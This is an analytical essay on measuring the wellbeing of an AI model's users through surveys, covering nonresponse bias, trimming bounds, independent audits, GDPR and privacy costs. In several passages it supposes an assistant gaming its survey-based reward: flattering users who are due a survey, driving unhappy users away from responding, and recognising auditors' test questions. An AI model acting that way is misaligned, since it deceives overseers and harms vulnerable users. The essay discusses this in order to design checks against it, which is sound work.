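Questions that ask for written answers are probably the most exposed to AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with such a question, although this doesn't prove that they used AI. A rating from 0 to 10 takes one tap, so an honest member has little reason to have AI answer it. Recruiting by post makes it harder for a fraudster to open hundreds of accounts, and the organisation can telephone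 a random sample of members to check that they answered for themselves.

### Linking answers to usage records

Usage records could show who uses the assistant, how often and in which version. The survey organisation can combine these records with members' survey answers if the members consent.

*The Rise of AI Companions* shows how many people might agree to share their chats. Participants earned $4 for the survey and could earn another $20 by supplying their Character.AI chats. To share them, participants installed a browser extension to export the chats, removed anything they wanted to keep private, and uploaded the file. Of the 1,131 participants, 237 (21%) did so, supplying 464,687 messages.

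Compared with the other participants, these donors had lower wellbeing, had used Character.AI for longer, and were more willing to tell chatbots about themselves. The paper's text also describes them as heavier users, but its regression table shows the opposite. Donors chose which conversations to share, and the researchers think that having to install an extension favoured people with good computer skills.

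This selection may have affected the findings. Across the whole survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing. In the analysis based on donated chats, the association disappeared, even though the researchers adjusted for who donated. The confidence interval from the donated-chat analysis excluded the whole-survey estimate, so the smaller sample alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the two analyses also measured companionship differently, which may account for some of it.

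In the running example, suppose 30% of the panel's users who are doing badly agree to link their records, and 20% of those doing well. The linked group would contain 147 people doing badly and 392 doing well, and its mean score would be 5.64, compared with 6.0 for all the panel's users. The developer should therefore calculate the score from all the panel's users, and use the linked records only to check what people say about their use. To detect a 0.2-point difference within the linked group alone, the developer would need to screen about 111,000 adults for each sample.

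It is safer for panel members to download their own records and give them to the survey organisation, as the Character.AI users did, than for the organisation to send members' account names to the developer. The names would show the developer who is on the panel, and that information might also reach the assistant.

### A check or a training signal

A developer could use the panel's score to check its in-product survey, or it could make the score part of the assistant's reward. There is a reasonable case for the second option. If the panel gives the least distorted measure of wellbeing, it seems perverse to train on a worse one. And if the panel keeps following former users, the assistant can't raise its score by driving unhappy people away.

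But the panel would make a poor reward. A few thousand ratings collected twice a year can't show which of millions of conversations helped, and without linked records the developer gets only one average per wave. With 2,450 users, that average has a standard error of 0.05 points. If the developer tested 20 equally good versions on separate samples of this size, the highest-rated version would typically score about 0.09 points above the average of all 20 by chance. The test would also require screening almost half a million adults.

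Linked records could connect ratings to particular conversations, but only for panel members who agreed to the linking, so training on those ratings would favour whatever suited those members. It would also reward any behaviour that raises the panel's score without improving people's lives, and the developer would have no independent measure left to detect this with.

A panel used as a check can be much smaller, because about 200 users are enough to expose a bias as large as the one in the running example. Repeating the comparison would show whether the gap between the two scores was growing. The check loses its independence if the team keeps discarding versions until the panel approves of one, because choosing versions this way is a slow form of training. The developer should decide in advance how often to consult the panel and how large a gap would stop a release.

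The developer could also split the panel's users into two halves at random. It could use one half to correct the in-product score from time to time, while the survey organisation withholds the other half's results from the training team until the developer has chosen a version. Each half would have 1,225 users, enough to detect a difference of about 0.28 points between the halves.

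## Checking that the sample is still independent of the system

Even when a developer's survey plan follows all of these designs, the assistant can still shape the sample. A forgotten filter may remove distressed users before the draw, or a memory feature may give the assistant access to the list of people about to receive a survey. An auditor from outside the team that trains the assistant can check the survey for such failures. The invitations are a sensible place to start, because an error there would distort every later comparison.

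### Comparing the people invited with the frame

The auditor compares the 10,000 people invited with the million on the frame, using facts recorded before the draw, such as country, account age and days of use in the previous month. A random draw leaves only chance differences, and the auditor can calculate how large those should be. In the running example, 18% of users used the assistant less last month than the month before. In a random sample of 10,000, that share has a standard error of 0.38 percentage points, so it should nearly always fall between 17% and 19%.

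Suppose that just before the draw, the crisis-flagging software from the earlier example removes a quarter of the people doing badly, and nobody tells the auditor. Only 16.3% of the people invited will then have cut down their use, which is more than four standard errors too low. The auditor will know from this that the invitations were not a random draw from the frame, though not why.

An auditor who compares 20 facts at the usual 5% threshold should expect one false alarm even if the draw was perfectly random. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a similar check with a threshold of 0.05%. At that threshold, 20 comparisons would raise a false alarm only about 1% of the time.

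Repeating the draw with the revealed seed is a stricter test, but neither test can show that the frame was incomplete. Facebook gave the research group Social Science One data that left out about half of Facebook's US users, and the group worked with the data for two years without noticing. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that the Italian researcher Fabio Giglietto discovered the error by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. The auditor of a wellbeing survey should likewise compare the size of the frame with a count from a separate system, such as login or billing records.

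### Comparing response and departure between versions

An A/B test assigns users at random, so any difference between the groups in who answers or who leaves must come from either the versions or chance. To test for such differences, the auditor needs a list of everyone assigned to each version, including people who have since left, and a record of who was invited, who answered and who was still using the assistant some months later. If 10,000 people per version receive an invitation, and 40% answer under version A but 34% under version B, the gap is almost nine times its standard error, which means the version is affecting who answers.

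Before showing anyone the results of an A/B test, Microsoft checks whether the number of users counted in each version matches the planned split. About 6% of its tests fail this check. In one test on its MSN website, some people used a version with 16 rotating cards instead of 12 so much that bot-detection software mistook them for bots and removed them from the data. Their removal made the extra cards appear to reduce engagement, and the result reversed once the team fixed the error.

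A comparison between two versions can be unfair even when their response rates are equal. Suppose that under each version, 80% of people are doing well and would score their wellbeing at 7, while 20% are doing badly and would score it at 2. If 40% of those doing well and 10% of those doing badly answer under one version, and 35% and 30% answer under the other, both versions have a response rate of 34%. Their mean scores are 6.71 and 6.12, even though neither version has changed anyone's wellbeing.

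A small difference in response rate can also be hard to distinguish from chance. In the earlier A/B test with 100,000 users per version, the new version lost 400 discontented respondents. Their absence lowered the response rate from 34.0% to 33.6%, a drop of less than two standard errors, but raised the score by almost four standard errors.

Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2026) recommend a better test in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, using scores collected before the experiment began. The auditor compares these scores between the two versions' respondents and, separately, between their nonrespondents. In a review of 96 field experiments, they found that 79% tested for a difference in attrition rates, while only 61% compared the characteristics of the people who remained or left. They also show that unequal attrition rates can be harmless if the extra people who answer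 resemble everyone else.

If the auditor of the A/B test knew from an earlier survey who was discontented, the problem would be obvious. In that group, 10% answered under the old version and 8% under the new one, a difference of seven standard errors. Checking account records instead would be less sensitive. Among people whose use had dropped, the response rates would be 23.3% and 22.2%, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors.

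The comparison has to include facts related to why people drop out. *Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on positive feedback for people who ask questions online, lost 32.8% of its control group and 28.5% of the group that received the most feedback. The remaining users in the two groups still had fairly similar characteristics, but their questions differed. Unanswered questions were more likely to disappear from the site, so 20.7% of the remaining control questions already had an answer at the start, compared with 13.8% in the other group.

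### Trimming bounds for unequal response

When response rates differ, the auditor can still work out how much this could distort a comparison of scores. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method for this while studying whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. The programme also affected who had a job, and people without a job have no wage to compare.

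Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 people answer under version A and 3,400 of 10,000 under version B, and that everyone who would answer under B would also answer under A. About 3,400 of A's respondents would then have answered under either version, and the other 600 answered only because they had version A. These 600 make up

(40% − 34%) / 40% = 15%

of A's answers. Nobody can tell which answers are theirs, but the most extreme possibilities are that they gave the 600 highest ratings or the 600 lowest. The auditor therefore does the following:

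1. Remove the highest 15% of A's ratings, and subtract B's mean from the mean of the rest.
2. Put those ratings back, remove the lowest 15% instead, and subtract B's mean again.
3. Report both differences.

In the running example, suppose 40% of both groups answer under version A, which gives the true mean of 6.00. Under version B, only 10% of people doing badly answer, and the mean is 6.71. Neither version has changed anyone's wellbeing, but B looks better by 0.71 points. If the ratings within each group follow a bell curve, dropping the highest 15% of A's ratings gives a mean of 5.44, and dropping the lowest 15% gives 6.82. A's mean minus B's is therefore between −1.27 and +0.11, apart from sampling error. Because this range includes zero, the auditor can't conclude that B is better.

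Worst-case bounds would allow any difference from −6.5 to +6.1. Lee found a similar contrast for Job Corps four years after the study began, when more than 40% of participants had no wage. Worst-case bounds allowed any effect from about −75% to about +80%, while trimming narrowed the range to between −3.7% and +11.2%.

The auditor can use earlier scores to narrow the range further, by trimming separately within groups of people who started with similar scores and then averaging the results. This never widens the bounds, and *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) gives the formulas. Among people doing well, 40% answer under each version, so the auditor trims nothing. Among people doing badly, 40% answer under A and 10% under B, so the auditor trims 75% of A's answers. But this group contains only 200 of the 3,400 people who would answer whichever version they got, so the overall range shrinks to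 between −0.11 and +0.11.

Trimming relies on the assumption that switching versions affects response in only one direction. If version A persuades some people to answer, it must not put off anyone who would have answered under B. Lee calls this assumption "fundamentally untestable" when the data contain only assignments, responses and outcomes. Ghanem and colleagues think violations are especially plausible in experiments that compare two treatments, and a comparison of two assistant versions is one of these. A chattier version might encourage lonely people to answer but annoy people who want to get on with their work, making them less likely to answer.

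Without the assumption, trimming is informative only if the two response rates add up to more than 100%, which 40% and 34% don't. If following up with nonresponders raised the weighted response rate to 75% under each version, the auditor could trim a third of each version's answers, from opposite ends. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, instead replaces the strict assumption with a probabilistic one and adds an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

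The bounds also apply only to people who would answer under either version, so a version could make life worse for people who never answer without changing the result. The auditor should therefore report the response rates as a separate finding. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, which reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap. Pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using AI together produced far fewer documents, so the researchers calculated trimming bounds for document quality and also analysed whether each pair produced a document at all.

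### Comparing how the assistant treats people drawn and not drawn

Suppose the keeper of the seed draws the sample on 1 June, and the invitations go out on 15 June. During those two weeks, the assistant should treat the people drawn exactly as it treats everyone else. The auditor can check this by comparing conversations from the two groups on features such as reply length, amount of flattery and how often the assistant suggests seeking help. Whoever scores the conversations, whether a person or another AI model, shouldn't know which group each one comes from, because then any scoring mistakes should affect both groups equally.

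A difference too large to be due to chance suggests that the list has leaked to the assistant, or that the developer gave the people on the list a different version of the assistant. The comparison is weaker evidence after 15 June, once people know they are in the sample.

An average over everyone could miss special treatment of a small group. Suppose the assistant normally flatters people in 20% of conversations. It has learned to recognise the 2% of people who are easiest to influence, and it flatters them 70% of the time if they are due to receive a survey. With one conversation per person, the rate among the 10,000 people drawn rises only from 20% to 21%. That is 2.5 standard errors, which would not be flagged under Microsoft's strict threshold. Among the 200 people drawn who are easiest to influence, the difference is almost 18 standard errors. The auditor should therefore choose some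 groups in advance, such as people who mention distress, and run the comparison separately for each.

The comparison should use records of real conversations rather than an auditor's test questions. A platform that recognises test questions can answer them with a different model, so the answers may reveal little about how the assistant treats users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) examines this problem.

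### Following the gap between inside and outside scores

The slowest check compares the in-product score with one from outside the product, such as an external panel, at several points during training. A steady gap may reflect a bias present from the start, while a growing gap suggests that training is changing who answers. The table is valid only if the outside score is accurate.

| What happens during training | In-product score | Outside score | Gap |
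|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6.71 | 6.00 | 0.71 |
| People doing badly stop answering in the product | 7.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Everyone's life improves by half a point | 7.21 | 6.50 | 0.71 |
| Everyone learns to give ratings half a point higher | 7.21 | 6.50 | 0.71 |

A panel needs almost 1,200 users in each wave to show that the gap has grown from 0.71 to 1.00, about six times as many as it needs to detect the original gap.

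A gap between two data sources can usually be explained innocently, which is one more reason to set the threshold for an investigation in advance. Before anyone discovered the error in Facebook's data, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) had used the data to estimate that fake news received 10% of clicks. A separate sample from the research company Nielsen, restricted to the same links, gave 7%. In their addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, they explain that one possible reason was a difference between mobile and desktop use. When Facebook restored the missing users, its own data also gave 7%.

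### Who holds the seed, the logs and the right to publish

These checks are of little use if the team whose model is being tested controls the evidence. The developer has to supply much of the data, but it can divide the work so that nobody who benefits from a high score can alter the sample or suppress the result.

| Item | Who should hold it | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The auditor or an outside survey firm | Choosing a favourable sample or leaking the list |
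| Frame and logs of versions, invitations and answers | The developer, with a dated copy or hash held by the auditor | Changing the records later |
| Analysis plan | A public registry, before the first invitation | Choosing the comparisons that look best |
| Right to publish | The auditor | Burying a failed check |

The developer can reasonably ask for a fixed period before publication to review a report for privacy problems and factual errors. It should not be able to delay the report because it dislikes the findings.

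The logs should cover every version the developer tried and every change it made during the survey. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) explains that a developer can train many models, pick the one that suits it and disclose only that one. An auditor who retrained the model from the same code and data would find nothing wrong. Checking the code and data against a search plan registered in advance could expose this hidden selection. For a wellbeing survey, the plan should state how many versions the developer will compare and how it will choose between them.

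The analysis plan should also name the facts and groups the auditor will compare, the thresholds, the closing date and what happens after a failure. Otherwise the developer could keep changing the groups until a difference disappeared, or an auditor who wanted to find a problem could keep changing them until one appeared. The plan for *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), an experiment on how TikTok affects American views of China, includes a short rule of this kind. If attrition differs between groups at the 5% level, the researchers will report reweighted results and trimming bounds as appropriate.

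### Outside researchers with access to user data

Some companies have already let outsiders study their users. Meta and a group of academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, an account by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) adds that the company didn't pay the academics.

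The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interviewer quotes his conclusion that the work was trustworthy but should not be a model for future projects, because its independence was "by permission from Meta". Critics later pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed during one of the experiments. The changes altered the version used as the control, and the published paper didn't report them.

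The AI developer Anthropic (2026) has since tried a similar arrangement, letting researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The Oxford group is studying how people feel while using Claude. One early result is that people tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, confidential information, material that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

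However, Anthropic kept control of the data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the company drew each study's sample of about 250,000 conversations, ran the analyses on its own servers and made the final decision about which results to share. Claude read the conversations and answered the researchers' questions about them. The researchers saw only group totals and descriptions. Anthropic removed or edited less than 4% of the groups in each study. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

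These terms suited studies of how people use Claude. To audit survey sampling, an auditor would also have to control the sampling, or at least be able to reproduce it, and follow the same people from assignment to survey. The pilot drew a new random sample for each study and didn't support research over time. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks if the pilot did support such research.

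The same kind of tool could still compare how Claude treats people drawn for a survey with how it treats those not drawn, since that requires only totals for the two groups. Anthropic has also published the sampling window only after each study. This makes it harder for outsiders to plant conversations, but it doesn't stop the company from choosing a convenient window.

### Changes that pass every check

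The last two rows of the table of scores have identical numbers, though in one people's lives improve and in the other people learn to rate the same lives more highly. The first three checks can't distinguish these cases either, because in both the people invited still match the sampling frame, response and departure rates stay the same, and the assistant treats people drawn for the survey like everyone else.

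Comparing versions also reveals only differences between them. If the developer has trained every version on the same survey score, they may all have learned to discourage unhappy users from responding to the same extent. Keeping a random group of users on an older version would help, though those users would miss any improvements.

Outside scores fail as a check if the assistant affects both samples alike. Suppose it makes people who are doing badly more withdrawn, so they avoid all surveys. In the product, their response rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the score rises from 6.71 to 6.85. On the external panel, 3.2% of people doing well and 2.5% of people doing badly originally took part. Participation among those doing badly falls to 1.5%, and the panel's score rises from 6.18 to 6.48. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.53 to 0.37 points, although both are now further from the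 true mean of 6.0.

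## What the designs cost users in time and privacy

Every design so far takes two minutes of users' time, requires their telephone number or subjects them to an unwanted call. For a large product, the time is the smallest of these burdens.

### How often each user hears from the survey

Ratings in the running example have a standard deviation of 2.5, so a margin of error of m points requires

n = (1.96 × 2.5 / m)²

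answers from a random sample. A margin of 0.1 takes about 2,400 answers, or about 7,100 invitations if 34% of people respond. A developer that did this every week would send about 370,000 invitations a year, and each of the million users would get one every 2.7 years on average. If the questionnaire takes two minutes, the average user spends 15 seconds a year on it. The margin covers only sampling error, not the 0.71-point bias.

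If a study drew a new sample each week, about 5% of users would get two or more invitations in a year. Rotating groups like LinkedIn's would prevent these repeat invitations.

These numbers depend on a good response rate. Duan and colleagues cite an average of just 0.75% for online surveys. At that rate, the developer would need 320,000 invitations a week, and each user would get one about every three weeks. Other surveys also draw on the same people. If ten teams each ran a weekly survey of the original size, each user would get an invitation about every 14 weeks.

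Small products have to invite each user more often to reach the same margin. An assistant with 20,000 users needs slightly fewer answers, about 2,140, because they would make up a tenth of all its users, but it would still have to invite nearly a third of its users every week. If the developer instead left at least 12 weeks between invitations to the same user, as Google does, it could invite only about 1,670 people a week, and the margin would double to 0.2. Alternatively, it could keep the margin at 0.1 by publishing a score every four weeks.

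Small groups are even harder to survey. Suppose 2% of users rely on the assistant during a mental health crisis, and the developer wants to estimate their mean to within 0.3 points, which takes about 267 answers. If every user were equally likely to be invited, getting that many from the group would take about 13,300 answers overall, or 39,000 invitations. Oversampling the group avoids this, but it shifts the burden onto the people least able to bear it. If only 10% of the group responds, the developer has to invite 2,670 of its 20,000 members for each survey. With a weekly survey, someone in crisis would get an invitation every seven or eight weeks. Running it quarterly would reduce that to one in almost two years, which seems much more reasonable.

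Oversampling also requires a list of who is in the group. To survey people in crisis more often, the developer has to label their accounts.

### Survey fatigue

People who dislike a survey are more likely to skip the next one. Kostadintcheva, Kuha and Sturgis (2025), in *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel*, followed members of a randomly recruited British panel through 34 surveys. Of those who had enjoyed all of the previous survey, 15% had not responded by the third invitation, compared with 20% of those who had enjoyed only some of it or none. Once the researchers accounted for enjoyment of the most recent survey, dislike of earlier ones made no measurable difference. Nonresponse was also higher after surveys that took the typical member longer to complete.

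More frequent invitations did not seem to tire people. Nonresponse was 15% when the last survey was less than 30 days earlier and 19% when it was more than 112 days earlier. The researchers suggest that people who rarely hear from a panel lose their attachment to it. Most of the loss also came too early for fatigue to explain. Of the people who had agreed to join, 51% didn't answer their first invitation, and 28% of those who did answer it missed the second. After the fifth survey, the rate settled at around 8% per invitation.

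Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, had less success with frequent surveys. Their platform emails subscribers a personalized daily newsletter and a weekly survey. Although the subscribers have agreed to take part in research and the surveys are short, with one question for each thing they measure, engagement was "very low". The researchers are considering paying people to answer. They don't report a response rate, and it's unclear how much the weekly schedule and the lack of payment each contributed to the low engagement.

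Fatigue can bias a wellbeing score if unhappy people tire sooner, and they may well find it unpleasant to rate a life that is going badly. As an extreme case, suppose everyone doing well enjoys the survey and everyone doing badly does not, and that 15% of the first group and 20% of the second miss each wave, as in the British panel. The mean among respondents then rises from 6.0 to 6.05 after one wave. If nobody who misses a wave comes back, it reaches 6.40 after ten. The real effect is probably smaller, because some people do come back, and the British panel members most prone to negative emotions were about as likely to respond as the rest.

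An assistant that conducts the survey itself can make fatigue worse, because it can make the survey tedious for some people and pleasant for others. Repeated follow-up also adds to fatigue, since most of the extra calls go to people who didn't want to answer. To measure the effect of fatigue, the developer can invite a random half of a cohort every three months and the other half every six, then compare who is still answering after a year. If the people who drop out of the three-month group gave lower ratings at the start than those who drop out of the six-month group, the more frequent surveys are driving unhappy people away.

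### What each design has to know about people

A survey rating of 2 out of 10 reveals little about a user until someone links it to the user's account. That account may also hold a name, a payment card and a year of private conversations, all of which a thief or a court could obtain along with the rating.

A random draw needs the least information. The developer keeps the frozen list of users, the draw and one rating per respondent. Once it has calculated the weights, it can delete the link between the rating and the account. With fixed follow-up dates, it has to keep that link to match each person's answers from day 7 and day 180, which leaves it with a record of how that person felt over half a year.

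To follow up with nonresponders, the developer needs their telephone numbers or postal addresses, and it creates a record that these people chose not to answer. Someone else in the household may also see the letter or take the call. A man's wife, for example, may learn that he has been confiding in a chatbot.

Tracing former users intrudes more on privacy because the developer has to keep their contact details. Someone who closed an account over privacy concerns would reasonably expect the company to delete those details. With an external panel, the developer learns nothing new unless members link their usage records. If they do, the survey organisation can see when each person talked to a chatbot, alongside their name, address and mood.

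An independent audit requires giving another organisation a copy of the sampling frame and the logs, which include data about people who never took part in any survey.

### What European law allows

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's main law on personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) how the GDPR applies to studies. The public could comment on the draft until 25 June 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026).

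The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health. The EDPB gives information about pupils' mental well-being as an example of such data, so a developer can't safely assume that wellbeing ratings are exempt. The developer would usually need either a law that permits the study or each person's explicit consent. Individual countries can add conditions for health data.

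People must be free to refuse. A developer can't require users to join a study in order to use its assistant, unless the service and the research depend on each other. The EDPB also warns against relying on consent when people may not be able to give it freely. In its example, researchers studying a neurological disease exclude patients who are too ill to consent, which protects those patients. In a wellbeing survey, the same rule would raise the score by excluding some of the people doing worst.

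Researchers get some privileges under the GDPR, such as keeping data for longer, but only for genuine research. The EDPB lists six signs of it:

- a systematic method
- ethical standards
- results that others can check
- independent and qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new

A study that shows all six can be presumed to qualify, even if a company runs it for profit. The EDPB contrasts this with a retailer whose marketing staff analyse customers' purchases and keep the results to themselves. A wellbeing score that a product team calculates, never publishes and feeds into training looks much like the retailer's analysis. A study designed by outside researchers who are free to publish has a far better claim to qualify, so the independence that makes an audit credible also helps legally.

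Consent to research doesn't automatically extend to training. A developer that collects ratings for a study and later wants to use them as a training reward has to check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. If the new use goes beyond what people agreed to, the developer must ask them again or find another legal basis. Telling people from the start that their ratings will shape the assistant is simpler, but it could affect who answers, since devoted users might respond to help a product they like.

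People who withdraw their consent can have their answers erased, unless another legal basis justifies keeping them. Research is exempt only where erasure would probably make the study's aims impossible or seriously impair them. The EDPB expects this to be less likely when a study has many participants, and more likely when each of a few participants matters a lot or when researchers are partway through tracking a trend. A developer could hardly refuse one person among 3,400 respondents. It would have a stronger case for refusing one of the 160 or so people who answered after being traced, although some of them have the strongest reasons for wanting their answers erased. Whatever the developer lawfully did with an answer before the withdrawal remains lawful, so it should not have to retract a score it has already published.

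Consent can't be the legal basis for sending the first invitation, because the recipients haven't agreed to anything yet. If the developer relies on its legitimate interests instead, people can object for reasons specific to their situation. To override an objection on research grounds, the developer would have to show that using the person's data was strictly necessary for a task in the public interest. A company studying its own product would struggle to justify another phone call on that basis.

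On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the position includes a new definition of scientific research and some exemptions for researchers. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), which relies on the privacy group noyb, reports that companies would also be presumed to have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI, and so would not need consent. Noyb opposes the change, and the final law may not match its reading. If it does, training on survey answers could become legally easier, but people who felt tricked would still stop answering.

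### Protections and their price

The developer can ask people at sign-up whether it may contact them about research even after they stop using the product. They haven't used the assistant yet, so its behaviour can't affect their choice. If the developer waits until people cancel, those whom the assistant has annoyed will be the most likely to refuse.

In the earlier example, 1,000 cohort members doing badly and 800 doing well stop using the assistant. A score based only on those who stay is 6.39, and tracing those who left lowers it to 6.13. If only 60% of people doing well and 40% of people doing badly agreed at sign-up to later contact, tracing only those who agreed gives 6.21, so asking for consent loses about a third of the reduction. But this loss should stay about the same from one version of the assistant to the next, unlike the losses that training can increase. The record of who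 agreed, like the list of people drawn for a survey, should stay out of the assistant's reach.

Consent can also expire. In one of the EDPB's examples, a network of hospitals collects patients' data for five years and then has to ask for consent again. Each new request gives people a chance to reconsider, but by then the assistant may have influenced their decision.

Under split custody, no single organisation holds people's names, answers and usage records together. The EDPB describes a panel run by a research institute that knows who its members are. Outside researchers write the questions and receive answers labelled with codes, without contact details. In a wellbeing survey, an outside firm could contact the people sampled, give each a random number and pass on only their rating, survey weight and a few facts needed for analysis. The EDPB also suggests a data trustee, a neutral intermediary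 between those who hold data and those who use it.

These designs prevent anyone from looking up what happened in the conversations of a user who gave a survey rating of 2. They also slow deletion requests, which have to pass through several organisations.

Codes protect users' identities less well than they seem to. Fifty countries, 24 sign-up months and 30 levels of use make 36,000 combinations, with an average of 28 users in each. Adding three subscription types and four device types reduces that average to about two. A developer with its own usage records could then match many answers to accounts. Broader categories prevent this but make weighting and auditing less precise.

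According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm note, the Council's proposal would add an article making clear that coded data can be personal data for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. An outside analyst might benefit, but the developer probably wouldn't as long as it could match the codes to its own records. Critics quoted by The Paypers fear that companies would largely decide for themselves whether the data they held counted as personal.

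The GDPR requires the developer to decide in advance how long it will keep personal data, or how it will determine that period. After a set period, the panel in the EDPB's example deletes the details of people who ignore its invitation. A developer that did this too early could not follow up with people who hadn't answered. Before deleting the records, it can save counts of how many people in each group were invited, how many answered and how many refused. An auditor could still compare response rates from these counts, but could no longer repeat the sample draw.

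A short deletion period is especially harmful to tracing. If people leave at a steady rate over six months and the developer deletes their contact details after 90 days, it can no longer reach half of the 1,800 who left. That widens the worst-case bounds by 0.9 points. A better rule is to delete the details soon after the cohort's last survey and to tell people the deletion date when they join.

Limiting the number of attempts has little downside. Suppose each attempt to reach the people who haven't yet responded gets an answer from 30% of those doing well and 15% of those doing badly.

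| Attempts allowed | Estimated score | Calls or letters for 660 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.71 | 0 |
| One | 6.38 | 660 |
| Three | 6.30 | about 1,500 |
| Six | 6.21 | about 2,200 |

The first attempt to contact people removes almost half of the bias. Going from three attempts to six takes about 650 more calls or letters, many to people who have already ignored three, and improves the score by only 0.09 points. With numbers like these, three attempts would be a sensible limit.

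Finally, the developer can add random noise to the results it publishes, so that nobody can work out one person's answer from them. A common method, differential privacy, sets the amount of noise with a number called ε. Smaller values give more protection. At ε = 1, changing one person's answer can make any published result at most 2.7 times as likely. For the mean of n ratings from 0 to 10, the noise has a standard deviation of

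√2 × 10 / (n × ε).

With 3,400 answers, the noise is a negligible 0.004 points. With 40 answers, it is 0.35 points, almost as large as the sampling error, and it raises the margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.0. Noise therefore reduces precision most in small groups, where an auditor would look for signs that the assistant treats vulnerable people differently. It also protects only what the developer publishes, so the original answers on the server remain unprotected.

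### When people refuse contact

Tracing is meant to stop an assistant from gaining when unhappy people leave, but the assistant can still gain if those people refuse all further contact, as they should be able to.

Suppose that, among people who leave, 80% of those doing badly and 10% of those doing well ask the developer not to contact them. Tracing the others gives a score of 6.38, almost the same as the 6.39 without tracing. An assistant could cause these requests by making people angry, or innocently, by showing distressed users how to turn off messages they find stressful.

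Ignoring refusals would be wrong, and often illegal, but the developer can count them. The 880 people who refused remain in the cohort as missing and widen the worst-case bounds by 0.88 points. In an A/B test, the developer can compare how many people refuse under each version, and decide beforehand that a version with significantly more refusals doesn't count as an improvement, whatever its score. Under this rule, the assistant gains nothing from refusals that show up in the comparison, and nobody is pressured to stay.

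Offering "stop contacting me" and "delete my answers" as separate choices also helps. Many people who are tired of emails won't mind if the developer keeps the ratings they already gave. If one button did both, the developer would lose those ratings, which are the best evidence of whether the people who opted out were already unhappy.

### When pursuit is justified

The argument for pursuing people who don't reply is that an assistant trained only on willing respondents' answers may learn to neglect or repel everyone else. That could leave hundreds of thousands of people worse off, while pursuit disturbs only a few hundred. Silence also isn't always refusal, since some people never saw the invitation and others meant to answer but forgot. A random draw at least spreads the calls fairly, whereas a developer that looked for distressed users to question would single them out.

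Critics can reply that people who ignore a message have usually chosen to, and that a company shouldn't treat that choice as a problem to solve. A call about wellbeing may reach someone on the worst day of their year, or someone who left because they felt dependent on the assistant and are trying not to think about it. The call burdens the person who receives it, mostly for other people's benefit. The comparison with HIV clinics fails here because tracers in Zambia could offer patients life-saving treatment, while a survey caller has nothing comparable to offer and ultimately works for a business.

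Both arguments have merit, and the choice between them depends on what the developer will do with the answers. Calling people who have ignored an email can be justified if the answers will decide which version to release to a million people and an external panel can't settle the question first, but not if they will only go into a weekly chart for a product team. Even then, the developer should call only people who were told at sign-up that this might happen and didn't object. The caller should say straight away that the person can end all contact permanently with one word.

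Callers also need to know what to do if someone says they are thinking of suicide. They should offer help, even though this may change that person's later ratings.

### The designs compared on one programme

To compare the costs, suppose the developer wants a score every quarter. It either surveys 10,000 current users or follows a cohort of 10,000 for six months, during which half of those doing badly and 10% of those doing well stop using the assistant. Among those who stay, 40% of people doing well and 10% of people doing badly answer the first invitation. In pursuit, the developer contacts one in ten of the nonresponders again, and in tracing, it tries to reach 300 of the people who have left. With up to three attempts per person, both methods reach 70% of those doing well and 40% of those doing badly. The true mean score of everyone who was using the assistant at the start is 6.0.

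The count includes every email, letter and call. For cohorts, it also includes one message asking people to join and two asking them to confirm their contact details.

| Design | Contacts per 1,000 users a year | Personal data held | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite every current user | 4,000 | Ratings linked to about a third of accounts | 0.83 |
| Invite a random sample of current users | 40 | Ratings from about 3,600 people a quarter | 0.83 |
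| Random sample with pursuit | up to 48 | The same, plus phone numbers or addresses for about 640 people a quarter | 0.60 |
| Cohort with tracing | up to 156 | Ratings, plus contact details for 10,000 people a quarter, kept after they leave | 0.49 |
| Cohort with pursuit and tracing | up to 163 | The same, plus a record of who ignored the invitation | 0.30 |
| The same, tracing only people who agreed at sign-up | up to 127 | Lasting contact details for 5,600 people a quarter | 0.38 |
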